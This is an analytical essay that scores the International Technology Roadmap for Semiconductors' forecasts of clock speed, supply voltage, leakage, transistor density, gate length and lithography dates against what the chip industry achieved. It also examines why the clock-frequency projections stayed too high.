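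Kahng's slides also define a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development investment. This was close to how people used the term. Government agencies and industry consortia set their research priorities partly by the roadmap, and academics often justified their papers with the phrase "According to the ITRS". The Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chip companies fund university research, reorganised its programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, according to Khan.

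Contributors therefore had an interest in how the roadmap described their own fields. Kahng writes that his group's work often included advocacy for design software and the research behind it. For example, the group estimated that designing a chip for a portable device cost $25.7 million in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in design methods since 1993. The estimate may be sound, but the group made it to show the value of such research.

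### How a target can make itself true

A chip maker cannot use a new lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light, until the light source, the masks and the light-sensitive coatings are ready too. Different companies make these parts. A company that finishes early has to wait for revenue, and one that finishes late may lose its customers. A published date lets each company invest expecting the others to be ready at the same time. If enough of them do, the technology arrives on that date, partly because the roadmap set it.

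The semiconductor industry could hardly avoid coordinating, given the costs involved. Gargini estimated in 2002 that establishing the supporting industry for lithography with 13.5-nanometre light would cost about $1 billion. He argued that no single company or consortium could pay for the three changes of wavelength the industry needed that decade.

Gordon Moore said in a Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that his curve had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they had to stay on it to remain competitive. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* gives the same explanation. Schubert accepts this explanation for Moore's law but rejects it for the ITRS. He argues that companies agreed on the pace but left open how to achieve it, and that the roadmap was often wrong about the method.

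His best example is lithography with 157-nanometre light. The 2001 edition favoured it for the 65-nanometre node, and the 2003 edition still listed it as a preferred option for 45 nanometres. In May 2003 Intel announced it would drop the technology, and the other companies soon stopped too, after spending several hundred million dollars on it. The American toolmaker SVGL had a similar experience with 193-nanometre light, which it developed to meet the roadmap's goals. In June 1999 five participants withdrew from its programme, partly because of delays and partly because their requirements had changed. Chip makers had found they could keep using the older 248-nanometre machines. ASML, a Dutch competitor, later took over SVGL.

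A shared date thus holds only as long as the largest buyers keep to it. Schubert found that chip makers described the next generation of lithography as certain, while their suppliers, who would lose the most if it failed, were much more doubtful. One maker of specialised components said he would believe in it when he had received the orders.

Rivals can also treat the target as a time to beat. The 1994 roadmap assumed a new node every three years, but the industry then delivered one about every two. Khan attributes the faster pace to competition between microprocessor makers. A manager at a supplier told Schubert that the official timing was "fake", because every company wanted to beat the roadmap and so they made the public version a little slow. The people who wrote the roadmap knew about the pattern. In his 2002 slides, Kahng wrote that memory chips would return to a three-year cycle after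 2001, then added "but….so we have said before".

The manager's explanation rests on one anonymous interview and is hard to reconcile with the committee's stated aim of making the working groups less cautious. It also cannot explain why the official clock speed figures were far too high. Competition is the better explanation, because it applies only where companies know how to move faster if they spend more.

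### What coordination could not change

Investment could solve the gate insulator problem. The 2001 roadmap expected mobile chips to need a high-k material by around 2005, which gave researchers and suppliers a date to work towards, and Intel put such a material into production in 2007. But temperature largely sets how far the threshold voltage can fall before leakage becomes too high. Companies cannot remove that limit by coordinating or by investing in better versions of the same switch.

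According to Khan, the roadmap's 1994 edition stated that this limit would stop the voltage from falling and called for research into "novel devices", in a section entitled "Needs Not Addressed". The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject. By 2001 the tables had transistor speed rising by 17 percent a year, the historical rate, and to make this possible they allowed the leakage of fast transistors to increase a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016.

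Allan and colleagues explain that the roadmap's speed requirement for engineers designing future transistors was an extrapolation of past growth in processor clock speeds. This requirement led to high leakage and extremely thin insulators. They also warn that processors built from such transistors with existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packages by more than 25 times by 2016. The speed requirement was therefore compatible with the power limits only if somebody found a saving of that size elsewhere.

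Companies could still coordinate to fund a search for a different kind of switch. The industry set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative for that search in the mid-2000s, with support from government agencies. Khan concluded in 2017 that neither the initiative nor anyone else had found a successor to the silicon transistor.

### The model with no frequency growth

In 2007 Kahng's group accepted that a processor could not draw more than 130 watts and cut the growth of clock frequency in its model to 8 percent a year. Power would still have exceeded the limit, so to keep it flat the group added what Kahng calls a "magic, design-based" reduction of 5 percent a year in how much of the chip was switching. Over 15 years, these assumptions would make the clock 3.2 times as fast and cut switching activity by more than half.

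The group had considered a simpler model with no frequency growth. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Kahng writes that product frequencies "were already visibly flattening" when the group made its choice. The objection was that zero growth "would stall device and circuit innovation needed by other semiconductor products". The concern was reasonable, because when the processor group lowered its frequency growth, the device group lowered its requirement for transistor speed growth from 17 percent a year to 13. Zero growth might have lowered that requirement much further, although makers of other chips still wanted faster transistors.

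Kahng co-chaired the group, so this is first-hand evidence, though he wrote it six years later and does not name the people who made the argument. It shows that in at least one important row, the group chose a number partly for its effect on readers. The 8 percent figure is defensible as a target for device research, but as a forecast of processor speed it was higher than the group's evidence suggested.

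### Judging a target fairly

Whether the industry met a target is only part of the test. It also matters whether the authors flagged the conditions that nobody knew how to satisfy, and how readers used the number. The same result can look quite different depending on which standard applies:

| Result | Judged as a forecast | Judged as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Industry reaches the value on time | Right | Met, possibly with the roadmap's help |
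| Industry reaches it years early | Wrong: too slow | Met |
| Industry misses a white or yellow cell | Wrong | Missed without a warning |
| Industry misses a red cell | Wrong, despite the stated doubt | Missed after a warning |

The last row's defence of the roadmap is too generous. So many cells were red, and red covered both the difficult and the impossible, that readers could learn little from a red cell about which trend would break. The explicit statement that power would exceed its limit 25-fold was far more useful.

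Insiders knew how to discount the roadmap's numbers. Schubert's interviewees all stressed that reading it took skill, and he remarks that a company that took its dates literally would very probably go bankrupt. Outsiders were more likely to copy a row of figures into a chart, as somebody did with the 2006 figures that pointed to 20 GHz by 2012. Without the original colour coding and footnotes, readers can mistake a target for a forecast. Scenario writers who take hardware projections from industry sources are in the same position as these outsiders, so for their purposes the clock-speed figures have to be scored as forecasts, whatever the committee meant.

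## Clock frequency and voltage: the forecasts that failed

The ITRS raised its clock frequency forecasts in 2003, a year before Intel cancelled its high-frequency designs. The 2001 edition had forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), the new edition's summary tables, raised these to 15.1 GHz and 39.7 GHz, and forecast 53.2 GHz for 2018. No commercial processor has come near any of these speeds.

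### The score, edition by edition

The glossary in the 2000 update of the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* defines the main clock row as the speed of "high-performance, lower volume microprocessors". The fair comparison is therefore with the fastest chips anyone sold, whatever they cost. Those were in IBM's mainframes, which reached 5.2 GHz in 2010 and 5.5 GHz in 2012, while ordinary desktop and server processors stayed around 4 GHz. The table below compares the forecasts with both 4 GHz and 5.5 GHz and gives each error in doublings:

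$$\text{error} = \log_2 \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}}$$

An error of +1 means that the forecast was twice the outcome, and +2 that it was four times the outcome.

| Edition | Growth assumed per year | Forecast | Years ahead | Error against 4 GHz | Error against 5.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, local clock | 17% | 13.5 GHz in 2014 | 15 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| 1999, across-chip clock | 8% | 3.6 GHz in 2014 | 15 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
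| 2000 update, "without innovation" | 19%, then 12% | 9.6 GHz in 2014 | 14 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 2001 | 21% | 11.5 GHz in 2010 | 9 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| 2001 | 21% | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | 15 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| 2003 | 21% | 20.1 GHz in 2012 | 9 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 2003 | 21% | 39.7 GHz in 2016 | 13 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| 2005 | 17% | 20 GHz in 2012 | 6 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 2007 | 8% | 9.4 GHz in 2016 | 9 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
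| 2011 | 4% | definition changed | – | – | – |

The 20 GHz in the 2005 row comes from the 2006 figures in Gropp's chart. It matches the 2003 edition's number for 2012, so the contributors probably carried the forecast over unchanged. The 2007 edition's forecast of 9.4 GHz comes from starting at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and growing 8 percent a year for nine years.

The 2003 roadmap's nine-year forecast of clock frequency was less accurate than the 2001 edition's, and the 2007 edition's was more accurate than both. The 2007 forecast was still too high, by somewhat less than a factor of two, even though clock frequencies had stopped rising before work on that edition began.

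### A good record until 2005

The clock forecasts looked reliable in 2004 and 2005. The 1999 edition gave 3.5 GHz for 2005, and the fastest desktop processors by then ran at just under 4 GHz, so a forecast made six years ahead was too low by only about a tenth of a doubling. An article on the trade site Design & Reuse, *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, lists 2.5 GHz for 2002 and 4.15 GHz for 2005, which were also about right. It attributes these figures to the 1999 edition, but they match that edition's figures moved forward by a year, so they probably come from the 2000 update.

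If anything, the industry had been beating the roadmap. The 1999 edition forecast 2.5 GHz for 2003, but the 2003 ITRS started from 3.0 GHz for that year, so raising the forecast might have looked like a sensible correction.

The error then grew quickly. The 2003 edition forecast 9.3 GHz for 2007, one of its near-term years. The 2007 edition put the actual starting point for that year at 4.7 GHz, about half the forecast.

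The 2001 edition did forecast a slowdown. Clock speed had been doubling every two years, and at that rate the edition's starting figure of 1.7 GHz would have reached about 300 GHz by 2016. The edition forecast 28.8 GHz, which is 3.4 doublings below that trend, while the 5.5 GHz of the fastest mainframes is 5.8 doublings below it. The edition split the trend into two factors, much as Moore did in 1975, and correctly concluded that one was nearly exhausted, but it assumed the other would keep growing at its historical rate.

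### Two lower forecasts

The 1999 edition had two clock rows for high-performance processors. The local clock applied to small regions of the chip, and the across-chip clock to signals that travelled its full width. The across-chip clock was much slower because long wires do not speed up when transistors shrink. Its forecast, which rose from 1.2 GHz in 1999 to 3.0 GHz in 2011 and 3.6 GHz in 2014, is the best long-range clock forecast in the record.

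The earlier across-chip clock forecast was right for the wrong reason, because wires limited the clock in its model, whereas power limited the clocks of real processors. The 2001 edition dropped the wire delay from its model on sound technical grounds, but its forecast was much worse. Designers had learned to let a signal take several clock cycles to cross the chip, as in Intel's Pentium 4, so slow wires no longer limited the clock. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter with the processor model, the time needed for local computation now determined the clock.

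A chart in Kahng's 2002 slides shows another low forecast, labelled as a scenario "w/o innovation" from the 2000 update. It assumes that transistors keep shrinking but designers find no other way to raise clock frequency, which then doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 1.2 GHz in 1999, this gives 3.4 GHz in 2005, 4.8 GHz in 2008 and 9.6 GHz in 2014.

The chart's labels pair 3.4 GHz with 32 nanometres and 4.8 GHz with 22 nanometres. The nanometre figures are gate lengths, which were much smaller than the node names of the time. A reader who mistakes them for manufacturing nodes will date them to the 2010s, when the frequencies would have been almost exactly right. Read correctly, the scenario was very accurate for 2005 but too high by nearly a factor of two for 2014, even compared with mainframes. The update itself also sets out three scenarios,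 but they concern how soon memory chips would shrink, not clock speed.

### How 28.8 GHz came about

The 2001 edition's clock figures follow from a calculation in which *System Drivers* measures each clock cycle in standard gate delays. The standard gate is an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, driving a load four times its own input capacitance. A cycle lasted about 32 of these delays at the 180-nanometre node and 26 at 130 nanometres. Reducing the number of gate delays per cycle had provided about half of the historical doubling of clock frequency per generation.

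The chapter gives three reasons why cycles could not keep getting shorter in this sense:

- A circuit cannot produce a clean clock pulse with a period below six to eight gate delays.
- Every extra step needs storage circuits at its boundary, which use up two or three delays of each cycle in the common design.
- Basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest memory, make 14 to 16 delays a practical minimum.

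The model therefore fixed the cycle at 16 delays from the 90-nanometre node on. After that, the clock could rise only as fast as transistors did. One gate delay is roughly 14 times the basic transistor delay in the roadmap's device tables, so the clock frequency is

$$F = \frac{1}{16 \times 14 \times \tau}$$

where τ is the transistor delay. Putting in the delays that Kahng's slides list for high-performance transistors reproduces the published clock row almost exactly:

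| Year | Transistor delay (picoseconds) | Calculated clock | Clock in the 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.86 | 5.2 GHz | 5.2 GHz |
| 2007 | 0.66 | 6.8 GHz | 6.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 0.39 | 11.4 GHz | 11.5 GHz |
| 2013 | 0.23 | 19.4 GHz | 19.3 GHz |
| 2016 | 0.16 | 27.9 GHz | 28.8 GHz |

This formula does not take power into account. The device group had extrapolated its required transistor delays from past clock speeds. The processor group used those delays to forecast faster clocks, so they were not independent evidence for the forecast.

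The increase in 2003 probably came from assuming a shorter clock cycle. According to the 2007 edition, recent editions had fixed the cycle at 12 gate delays instead of 16, which by itself makes every clock a third faster. For the four later years listed in both the 2001 and 2003 editions, the 2003 figures are 19 to 38 percent higher. Twelve delays is also below the 14 to 16 that the 2001 edition had called a practical minimum. Within three years, designers were moving towards more gate delays per cycle to save power.

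### Threshold voltage and leakage

To keep transistors speeding up by 17 percent a year on a falling supply voltage, the device group had to lower the threshold voltage to almost nothing. Kahng's slides give these values for high-performance transistors in the 2001 edition:

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (V) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
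| Threshold voltage (V) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Leakage when off (µA per µm of width) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Current when on (µA per µm of width) | 926 | 954 | 1,091 | 1,250 | 1,492 | 1,507 |
| On-current divided by leakage | 93,000 | 9,500 | 1,100 | 420 | 210 | 150 |

The leakage figures show that the device group understood the physics. The threshold voltage falls by 187 millivolts while leakage rises a thousandfold, or tenfold for every 62 millivolts. That is almost exactly the theoretical figure for a perfect gate at room temperature.

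A threshold voltage of 3 millivolts was hardly workable. Thresholds varied by about 100 millivolts between real chips, so many transistors would never have switched off properly.

By a rough calculation, a chip's total leakage power would rise about 1,800 times from 2001 to 2016 if designers used only the fastest transistors. Leakage current per micrometre of transistor width rises a thousandfold while the supply voltage falls to a third, so leakage power per micrometre rises about 330 times. The 2001 edition projected that the number of transistors would double at each of five nodes. Each transistor would be about a sixth as wide by the end, so their combined width would rise 5.4 times. Over the same period, the power limit in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* rises only from 130 to 288 watts. Leakage of 0.13 watts in 2001, a thousandth of the limit, would have grown to more than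 230 watts by 2016 and left little for computing.

The contributors intended only part of each chip to use the fast, leaky transistors. Kahng's slides propose using them only where speed mattered and temporarily turning off idle parts of the chip. Both methods save power, but they weaken the case for a 28.8 GHz clock because the model assumed every part of the processor core would keep up with it.

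### Supply voltage

The supply voltage forecasts were too low, but they missed by less than the clock frequency forecasts, which were too high. Dennard, Cai and Kumar put the supply voltage of high-performance chips at 1 to 1.2 volts at the 90-nanometre node, and on Kogge's fit it then fell by about 7 percent per node. At that rate, a supply of 1.2 volts in 2004 would fall to about 1.0 volt after three more nodes, around 2010, and to a little over 0.8 volts after five. These are estimates of typical values, and many desktop chips ran at higher voltages under heavy load.

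| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition, fastest transistors | 2001 edition, lowest-leakage transistors | Outcome (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.2 V | 0.9 V | 1.2 V | 1.2 V |
| 2010 or 2011 | 0.6 V | 0.6 V | 1.0 V | 1.0 V |
| 2014 or 2016 | 0.6 V | 0.4 V | 0.9 V | 0.8 V |

For the fastest transistors, the 2001 edition's voltage forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6 for 2010 and 2 for 2016. At 0.8 volts instead of the forecast 0.4, each switch uses four times as much energy. For the same power, the clock then has to run four times slower, at about 7 GHz instead of the forecast 28.8 GHz. That is not far above the clock speeds of the fastest mainframes. The match is partly luck, because the 28.8 GHz design already exceeded its power limit, but it shows how much the clock forecast depended on the voltage forecast.

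The most accurate column was for the slowest, low-leakage transistors. The device group had designed these for phones and other battery-powered products, where leakage drains the battery even when the product is idle. The group kept their threshold voltage at about half a volt throughout, so their supply voltage could not fall far. High-performance processors ran into the same constraint a few years later. The published versions of the edition differ somewhat on these figures. For the low-leakage supply in 2016, the summary paper gives 1.1 volts and Kahng's slides give 0.9. The fastest transistors start at 1.1 volts in the paper and 1.2 in the slides.

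Contributors who worked on portable devices had already quantified the power problem. Kahng's slides include a model of a handheld computer with a power budget of 0.1 watts. By 2016, its peak consumption would have reached 31.4 watts, and designers would have needed to cut standby power 800-fold. According to the slides, chips for portable devices would face the problem before processors did.

### What the 2001 edition knew about power

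The clock forecast and the power limit could not both hold, as the figures in the summary tables show. Between 2001 and 2016, the frequency rises 17-fold and the number of transistors 32-fold, while the capacitance of each transistor falls to about a sixth and the square of the supply voltage to about an eighth. Multiplied together, these changes raise switching power about 12-fold. A chip that used its full 130 watts in 2001 would need nearly 1,600 watts in 2016, more than five times the limit.

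*System Drivers* gives a higher estimate, over 20 times the limit (the summary paper's figure was 25), because it also accounts for the leaky transistors. This warning comes one page after the start of the clock model in the same chapter. The chapter's alternative was for processors to contain less logic or switch less of it at a time. Its contributors also expected processors with several cores, starting at the 130-nanometre node, so they had identified part of the solution.

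Even the 288-watt limit was generous. A table of market needs in *System Drivers* lists power for computers as "flat to decreasing", because of the cost of cooling and the heat from a room full of machines. The 1999 edition's limit for 2014 was only 183 watts. If the contributors had held the limit at 130 watts, as they eventually did, the gap would have been more than twice as large.

### The 2007 revision

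In 2007 the processor group added a power limit to the clock model. That year's edition cites an "additional limitation from maximum allowable power dissipation" and allows frequency to rise by at most 1.25 times per generation, or about 8 percent a year with a new generation every three years. The device group kept its target of 17 percent a year for transistor speed for the time being, so the two projections no longer grew at the same rate. Over 15 years, transistors would become about ten times faster and clocks only about three times faster. The 2011 edition lowered clock growth again, to 4 percent a year, a rate that takes nearly 18 years to double frequency.

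The sources give three different figures for the power limit behind the 2007 revision. In that edition's chapter on processors, power levels off at about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and reliability concerns. A footnote to its summary tables gives "a maximum 200 watts/chip", and Kahng's 2013 paper gives 130 watts. The 120 watts describes products already on sale, and 130 is probably the rounded limit that the group used in its model. The 200 watts may have been a ceiling for the most expensive chips, but the footnote does not explain it. The choice of figure makes little difference to the verdict on the earlier forecasts, because going from 120 to 200 watts allows at most 1.7 times the clock speed at a fixed voltage, while the 2003 edition's forecast for 2012 was off by a factor of about four.

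Sebastian Nickel compared the editions to find out whether the industry had foreseen the break, and was puzzled by how late this revision came. The 2001 edition listed three reasons why clocks could not keep doubling with each generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions listed four. The list did not include the limit on a chip's total power until 2007.

The contributors to the 2001 edition did not use the power limit to calculate the clock, partly because the edition discussed power under a separate heading. They knew about the limit, as the paragraph on power management states that affordable packaging could not go on supporting the historical growth in frequency. The 2007 edition gives a list of reasons "as noted in the 2001 ITRS" that includes the heat produced by very short steps, but heat is not among the three reasons in the 2001 list.

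Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the problem, or had set ambitious targets and kept them until they had to be abandoned. Most of those who replied explained the physics. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to choose between "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" and that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

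Dennard's remark is one engineer's recollection, but it describes a reasonable calculation. A company can lose far more by wrongly giving up on a trend than by pursuing it for a few years too long, so it can be right to plan for an outcome it considers unlikely. Somebody who reads the plan as a forecast will overestimate how likely that outcome is.

### Why the figures stayed high

**Extrapolated transistor speed** is the best-supported explanation for the clock forecasts. The formula with 16 gate delays reproduces the 2001 roadmap's clock frequencies to within about 3 percent, and the only quantity that changes in it is transistor delay, extrapolated at its historical rate. This doesn't explain why nobody lowered the forecasts after calculating that the resulting chips would need over 20 times too much power.

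Separate working groups explain some of that. In the 2000 update, the design group was responsible for clock frequency and the process integration, devices and structures group for supply voltage, so each could take the other's figures as given. But the two groups were jointly responsible for maximum power, and the design group published both the clock model and the warning about power. Poor communication between specialists cannot explain a contradiction within one chapter. More likely, no one had the job of resolving it, since the roadmap's purpose was to point out gaps for researchers to close.

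**Keeping targets high for motivation** is documented for 2007, when the processor group rejected a model with no frequency growth because it might discourage research. There is no comparable first-hand account for 2001 or 2003. This explanation fits the 2001 edition fairly well, because a requirement that exceeds the power limit 20-fold makes a strong case for funding work on power. It fits the 2003 increase less well, because shortening the cycle from 16 gate delays to 12 required no improvement in transistors and mainly made the processor forecast more aggressive.

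The remaining explanation is **plain optimism**, which is hard to prove, though evidence in several places suggests it. For the 2000 update, the central committee considered three schedules for shrinking memory chips and built all its tables on the "most optimistic" one. The 2003 contributors raised a clock forecast that the industry had been beating, which was a natural response to past success but a bad one just before the trend broke.

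In 2002, Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted processors running at 30 GHz by 2010, even though he had given his conference warning about power only a year earlier. He was roughly continuing the historical trend, since doubling every two years from the roadmap's 1.7 GHz in 2001 would have given about 38 GHz. His figure was nearly three times the 2001 edition's forecast for the same year, and it was 2.4 doublings too high for mainframes and 2.9 too high for ordinary processors. He may have meant that Intel could reach 30 GHz if it solved the power problem, but his prediction did not include that condition.

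## Transistor density and manufacturing dates: a better record

Chip makers moved to smaller nodes faster than the early roadmaps projected. The 1994 roadmap assumed one new node every three years. According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), the industry reached 350 nanometres in 1995, 250 in 1997, 180 in 1999 and 130 in 2001, which is one node every two years. At the pace assumed in 1994, going from 350 to 130 nanometres would have taken nine years instead of six.

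If a node takes *T* years and multiplies lengths by about 0.7, lengths shrink each year by

$$1 - 0.5^{1/(2T)}$$

This comes to 11 percent a year for a three-year cycle and 16 percent for a two-year cycle. Over a 15-year roadmap, the three-year cycle gives five nodes and 32 times as many transistors in the same area, while the two-year cycle gives seven and a half nodes and about 180 times as many.

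### A slowdown forecast ten years too early

The contributors noticed the faster pace but kept expecting it to end. The 1999 edition brought the 180-nanometre node forward to 1999, then returned to a three-year cycle and left 130 nanometres in 2002. A year later the ITRS brought 130 nanometres forward to 2001 and considered three schedules for later nodes, all with three-year cycles. The 2001 edition acknowledged that the two-year cycle might continue, but its tables again used a three-year cycle from 2001 to 2016. Three years was a natural default because memory chips had followed that cycle, and a node had once meant a new generation of memory.

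Some of the apparent acceleration came from an arithmetic correction. After 130 nanometres, the 1999 edition listed nodes of 100, 70, 50 and 35. But 130 times 0.7 is 91, and Kahng shows the corrected series as 90, 65, 45 and 32. The correction made each target about a tenth smaller, equivalent to roughly a year of progress at the three-year pace.

By the 2009 edition, the contributors had accepted the faster pace for processors. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010), a set of slides on that edition, shows processor wiring on a two-year cycle until 2013 and a three-year cycle afterwards. The slowdown came soon after 2010 and was sharper than projected.

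### Half-pitch, forecast and actual

Node names are no use for scoring these forecasts because they stopped matching any physical length. Allan's slides give the half-pitch of the lowest wiring layer as 76 nanometres for the "45-nanometre" processors of 2007 and 38 nanometres for the "22-nanometre" node due in 2011. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) puts the tightest wiring of the "5-nanometre" node at a pitch of 36 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 18. From the "22-nanometre" node to the "5-nanometre" node, the number in the name fell by a factor of 4.4, while the half-pitch fell by a factor of 2.1.

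The table compares three editions' forecasts of processor half-pitch with the outcomes. The last column is the square of the ratio of forecast to outcome. A value above 1 means the industry's wiring allowed more transistors per unit of area than the forecast implied.

| Edition | Year forecast | Years ahead | Forecast (nm) | Outcome (nm) | Density from wiring, outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
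| 1999 | 2005 | 6 | 115 | 107 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 2008 | 9 | 80 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 1999 | 2014 | 15 | 40 | about 31 | 1.7 |
| 2001 | 2006 | 5 | 70 | 90 | 0.6 |
| 2001 | 2010 | 9 | 45 | 45 | 1.0 |
| 2001 | 2016 | 15 | 22 | about 26 | 0.7 |
| 2009 | 2020 | 11 | about 12 | 18 | 0.4 |

The outcomes up to 2010 come from a row labelled "~Actual" in Allan's slides. This row is the roadmap's smoothed series rather than measurements of particular chips, and its 2010 value was an estimate made during that year. The 2020 outcome comes from IEEE and may refer to a different wiring layer. The figures for 2014 and 2016 are interpolated between the 2010 and 2020 values, and the 2009 edition's figure for 2020 extends its 2019 value by a year.

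Even with those caveats, these errors are smaller than those for clock frequency. The worst density error in the table is a factor of 2.3 after 11 years, while the 2003 edition's clock forecast was off by a factor of about four after nine years, even compared with the fastest mainframes.

The 2001 edition's forecast for 2010 was exactly right because two errors cancelled. Judged against Allan's series, its starting value for 2001 was a full node too small (150 nanometres, against 214 in the series), and the pace it forecast after 2004 was too slow. The industry started behind the forecast but moved faster, and caught up in 2010. The starting error may be overstated, since a smoothed series is least reliable at its ends.

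Memory chips followed the 2001 edition more closely. It forecast a half-pitch of 65 nanometres for 2007 and 45 for 2010, and Allan gives 68 and 45. Between 2000 and 2010, memory advanced one node every two and a half years, halfway between the two cycles the contributors had argued about.

The 2009 edition had the largest error. After a decade of overly cautious forecasts, it adopted the two-year cycle just as the fast period was ending, much as the roadmap had raised its clock forecast in 2003. From 2010 to 2020, the half-pitch fell from 45 to 18 nanometres, or one node every 3.8 years.

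### Transistors per chip and tighter layouts

A chip's density depends only partly on its wiring. Designers can also fit each circuit into fewer squares of the wiring grid, which is the "cleverness" that Moore considered nearly exhausted in 1975. The 2001 edition also treated this source of progress as almost used up. It projected that a logic gate would take up 320 squares, each one half-pitch wide, throughout the period, and that an on-chip memory cell would shrink only from 126 squares to 106.

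Both forecasts were too cautious. For 2007, the 2001 edition's figures imply a memory cell of 0.47 square micrometres and a logic gate of 1.35. The 2009 edition put the cell's area at 60 times the square of the half-pitch and the gate's at 175 times. The half-pitch in 2007 was 76 nanometres, which gives 0.35 and 1.01 square micrometres. About a third more circuits therefore fitted in the same area than forecast, even though the wires were wider.

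The forecast of transistors per processor held up well too. The 2001 edition projected 2.2 billion on a high-performance processor in 2010, and Allan's slides mention an Intel server chip with 2 billion, due in early 2010. Similar counts don't establish similar densities, because the roadmap assumed a chip of 310 square millimetres and a maker can fit more transistors by building a larger one.

For memory, the forecasts of bits per chip were less accurate than the forecasts of dimensions. The 2001 edition forecast 4-gigabit chips in production in 2007 and 8-gigabit chips in 2010. Samsung was only starting mass production of a low-power 4-gigabit chip around the beginning of 2010, although the chip's wiring was as fine as the forecast required. Part of the reason is that memory makers chose smaller chips. The 2001 edition assumed a chip area of about 180 square millimetres for these generations,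 while the areas in the 2009 edition's model fell below 60.

### Gate length

Transistor gate length is the one physical dimension that the roadmaps got badly wrong. The 1999 edition forecast 65-nanometre gates for 2005. Manufacturers had them by 2001, because they had learned to etch the gate narrower than the line they printed. The 2001 edition started from the new figure and projected that gates would shrink to 9 nanometres in 2016.

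That schedule implied gates of about 16 nanometres in 2011, but Intel's 22-nanometre node, introduced that year, had gates of 26 nanometres. By then the contributors had slowed the schedule for shortening gates to 3.8 years per node. Shortening the gate brings the source and drain closer together, which weakens the gate's control over the barrier between them and lets more current leak. Leakage, which also stopped the supply voltage from falling, therefore limited how short gates could be.

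The density forecasts probably held up after the end of Dennard scaling mainly because wires can be packed more tightly without lowering the voltage. The clock forecasts depended on shorter gates, lower thresholds and lower voltages together.

### What became of the red brick wall

According to the 1999 edition of the ITRS, the "red brick wall" at 100 nanometres could block further scaling by 2005. Two years later, the ITRS moved the date to 2003 because progress had sped up and the new schedule put the 100-nanometre node in that year.

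In Allan's series, memory chips passed a half-pitch of 100 nanometres between 2004 and 2005, and processors between 2005 and 2006. Neither series shows a pause in shrinking at that point. The predicted wall was wrong as a forecast that shrinking would stop, but the warning was only that trends might end if research produced no breakthroughs.

IEEE credits three changes to the transistor with carrying the industry forward, and gives their dates:

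- **Strained silicon** (2003) stretches or squeezes the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily.
- **High-k insulators** (2007) arrived together with metal gates.
- **The FinFET** (2011) raises the channel into a thin fin, so that the gate can control it from several sides.

Of the new techniques, only strained silicon arrived before the industry crossed 100 nanometres. For the next few years, manufacturers accepted thin, leaky insulators, a supply of around 1 volt and clock speeds that had stopped rising. They got past the wall partly by dropping some of the requirements in the red cells.

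IEEE presents the three changes as proof that the roadmaps identified problems early, since a plan from 1998 had already set them out. That is fair as far as it goes, but the organisation is describing its own predecessor and has picked three successes. The 2001 edition's dates for particular technologies make a more mixed list:

| Technology | Expected in the 2001 edition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
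| High-k insulator, low-power chips | about 2005 | First company used one in 2007, in processors |
| Metal gate | about 2007 | 2007 |
| FinFET or another double-gate transistor | about 2007 | 2011 |
| Lithography with 157-nanometre light | Preferred for the 65-nanometre node | Intel dropped it in 2003, and others followed |
| Extreme-ultraviolet or electron projection lithography | 45-nanometre node, about 2010 | Extreme ultraviolet in 2019, electron projection not adopted |
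| 450-millimetre wafers | about 2013 | Not adopted |

On the simplest reading, high-k insulators were two years late. The roadmap's contributors had expected makers of phone chips to need them first, and Kahng expected high-performance processors to follow "in 2007 or beyond". High-performance processors came first instead, and the date was right for them. By the roadmap's definition of production, which requires two companies, high-k arrived in 2009.

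### Lithography and wafer size

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the machines it was meant to replace. An industry consortium began systematic work on EUV in 1997. The roadmap's 2001 edition stated that optical lithography would fall short from the 45-nanometre node, which it dated to 2010. In 2010, Allan still listed EUV as an option for 2013, so the forecast had slipped too. High-volume production started in 2019, according to IEEE, more than 20 years after the consortium began its work and about nine years after the 2001 edition's date.

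The delay had little effect on the accuracy of the density forecasts, because engineers printed much finer patterns with the old 193-nanometre light than expected. They filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, a method called immersion, which lets the light print finer lines. Allan's slides show immersion as the leading choice for a half-pitch of 45 nanometres in 2010. For finer patterns, manufacturers turned to double patterning, in which they print every second line and then the lines in between, so neither exposure has to resolve the full density. This requires extra masks and steps for each layer.

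The 2001 edition had warned readers not to treat its lists of solutions as endorsements, and it aimed to identify barriers rather than the most likely way around them. Its lithography pages met that aim, but they would still have misled anyone who reasoned that density depended on EUV and that EUV would arrive in 2010. Both assumptions were wrong, though the errors offset each other.

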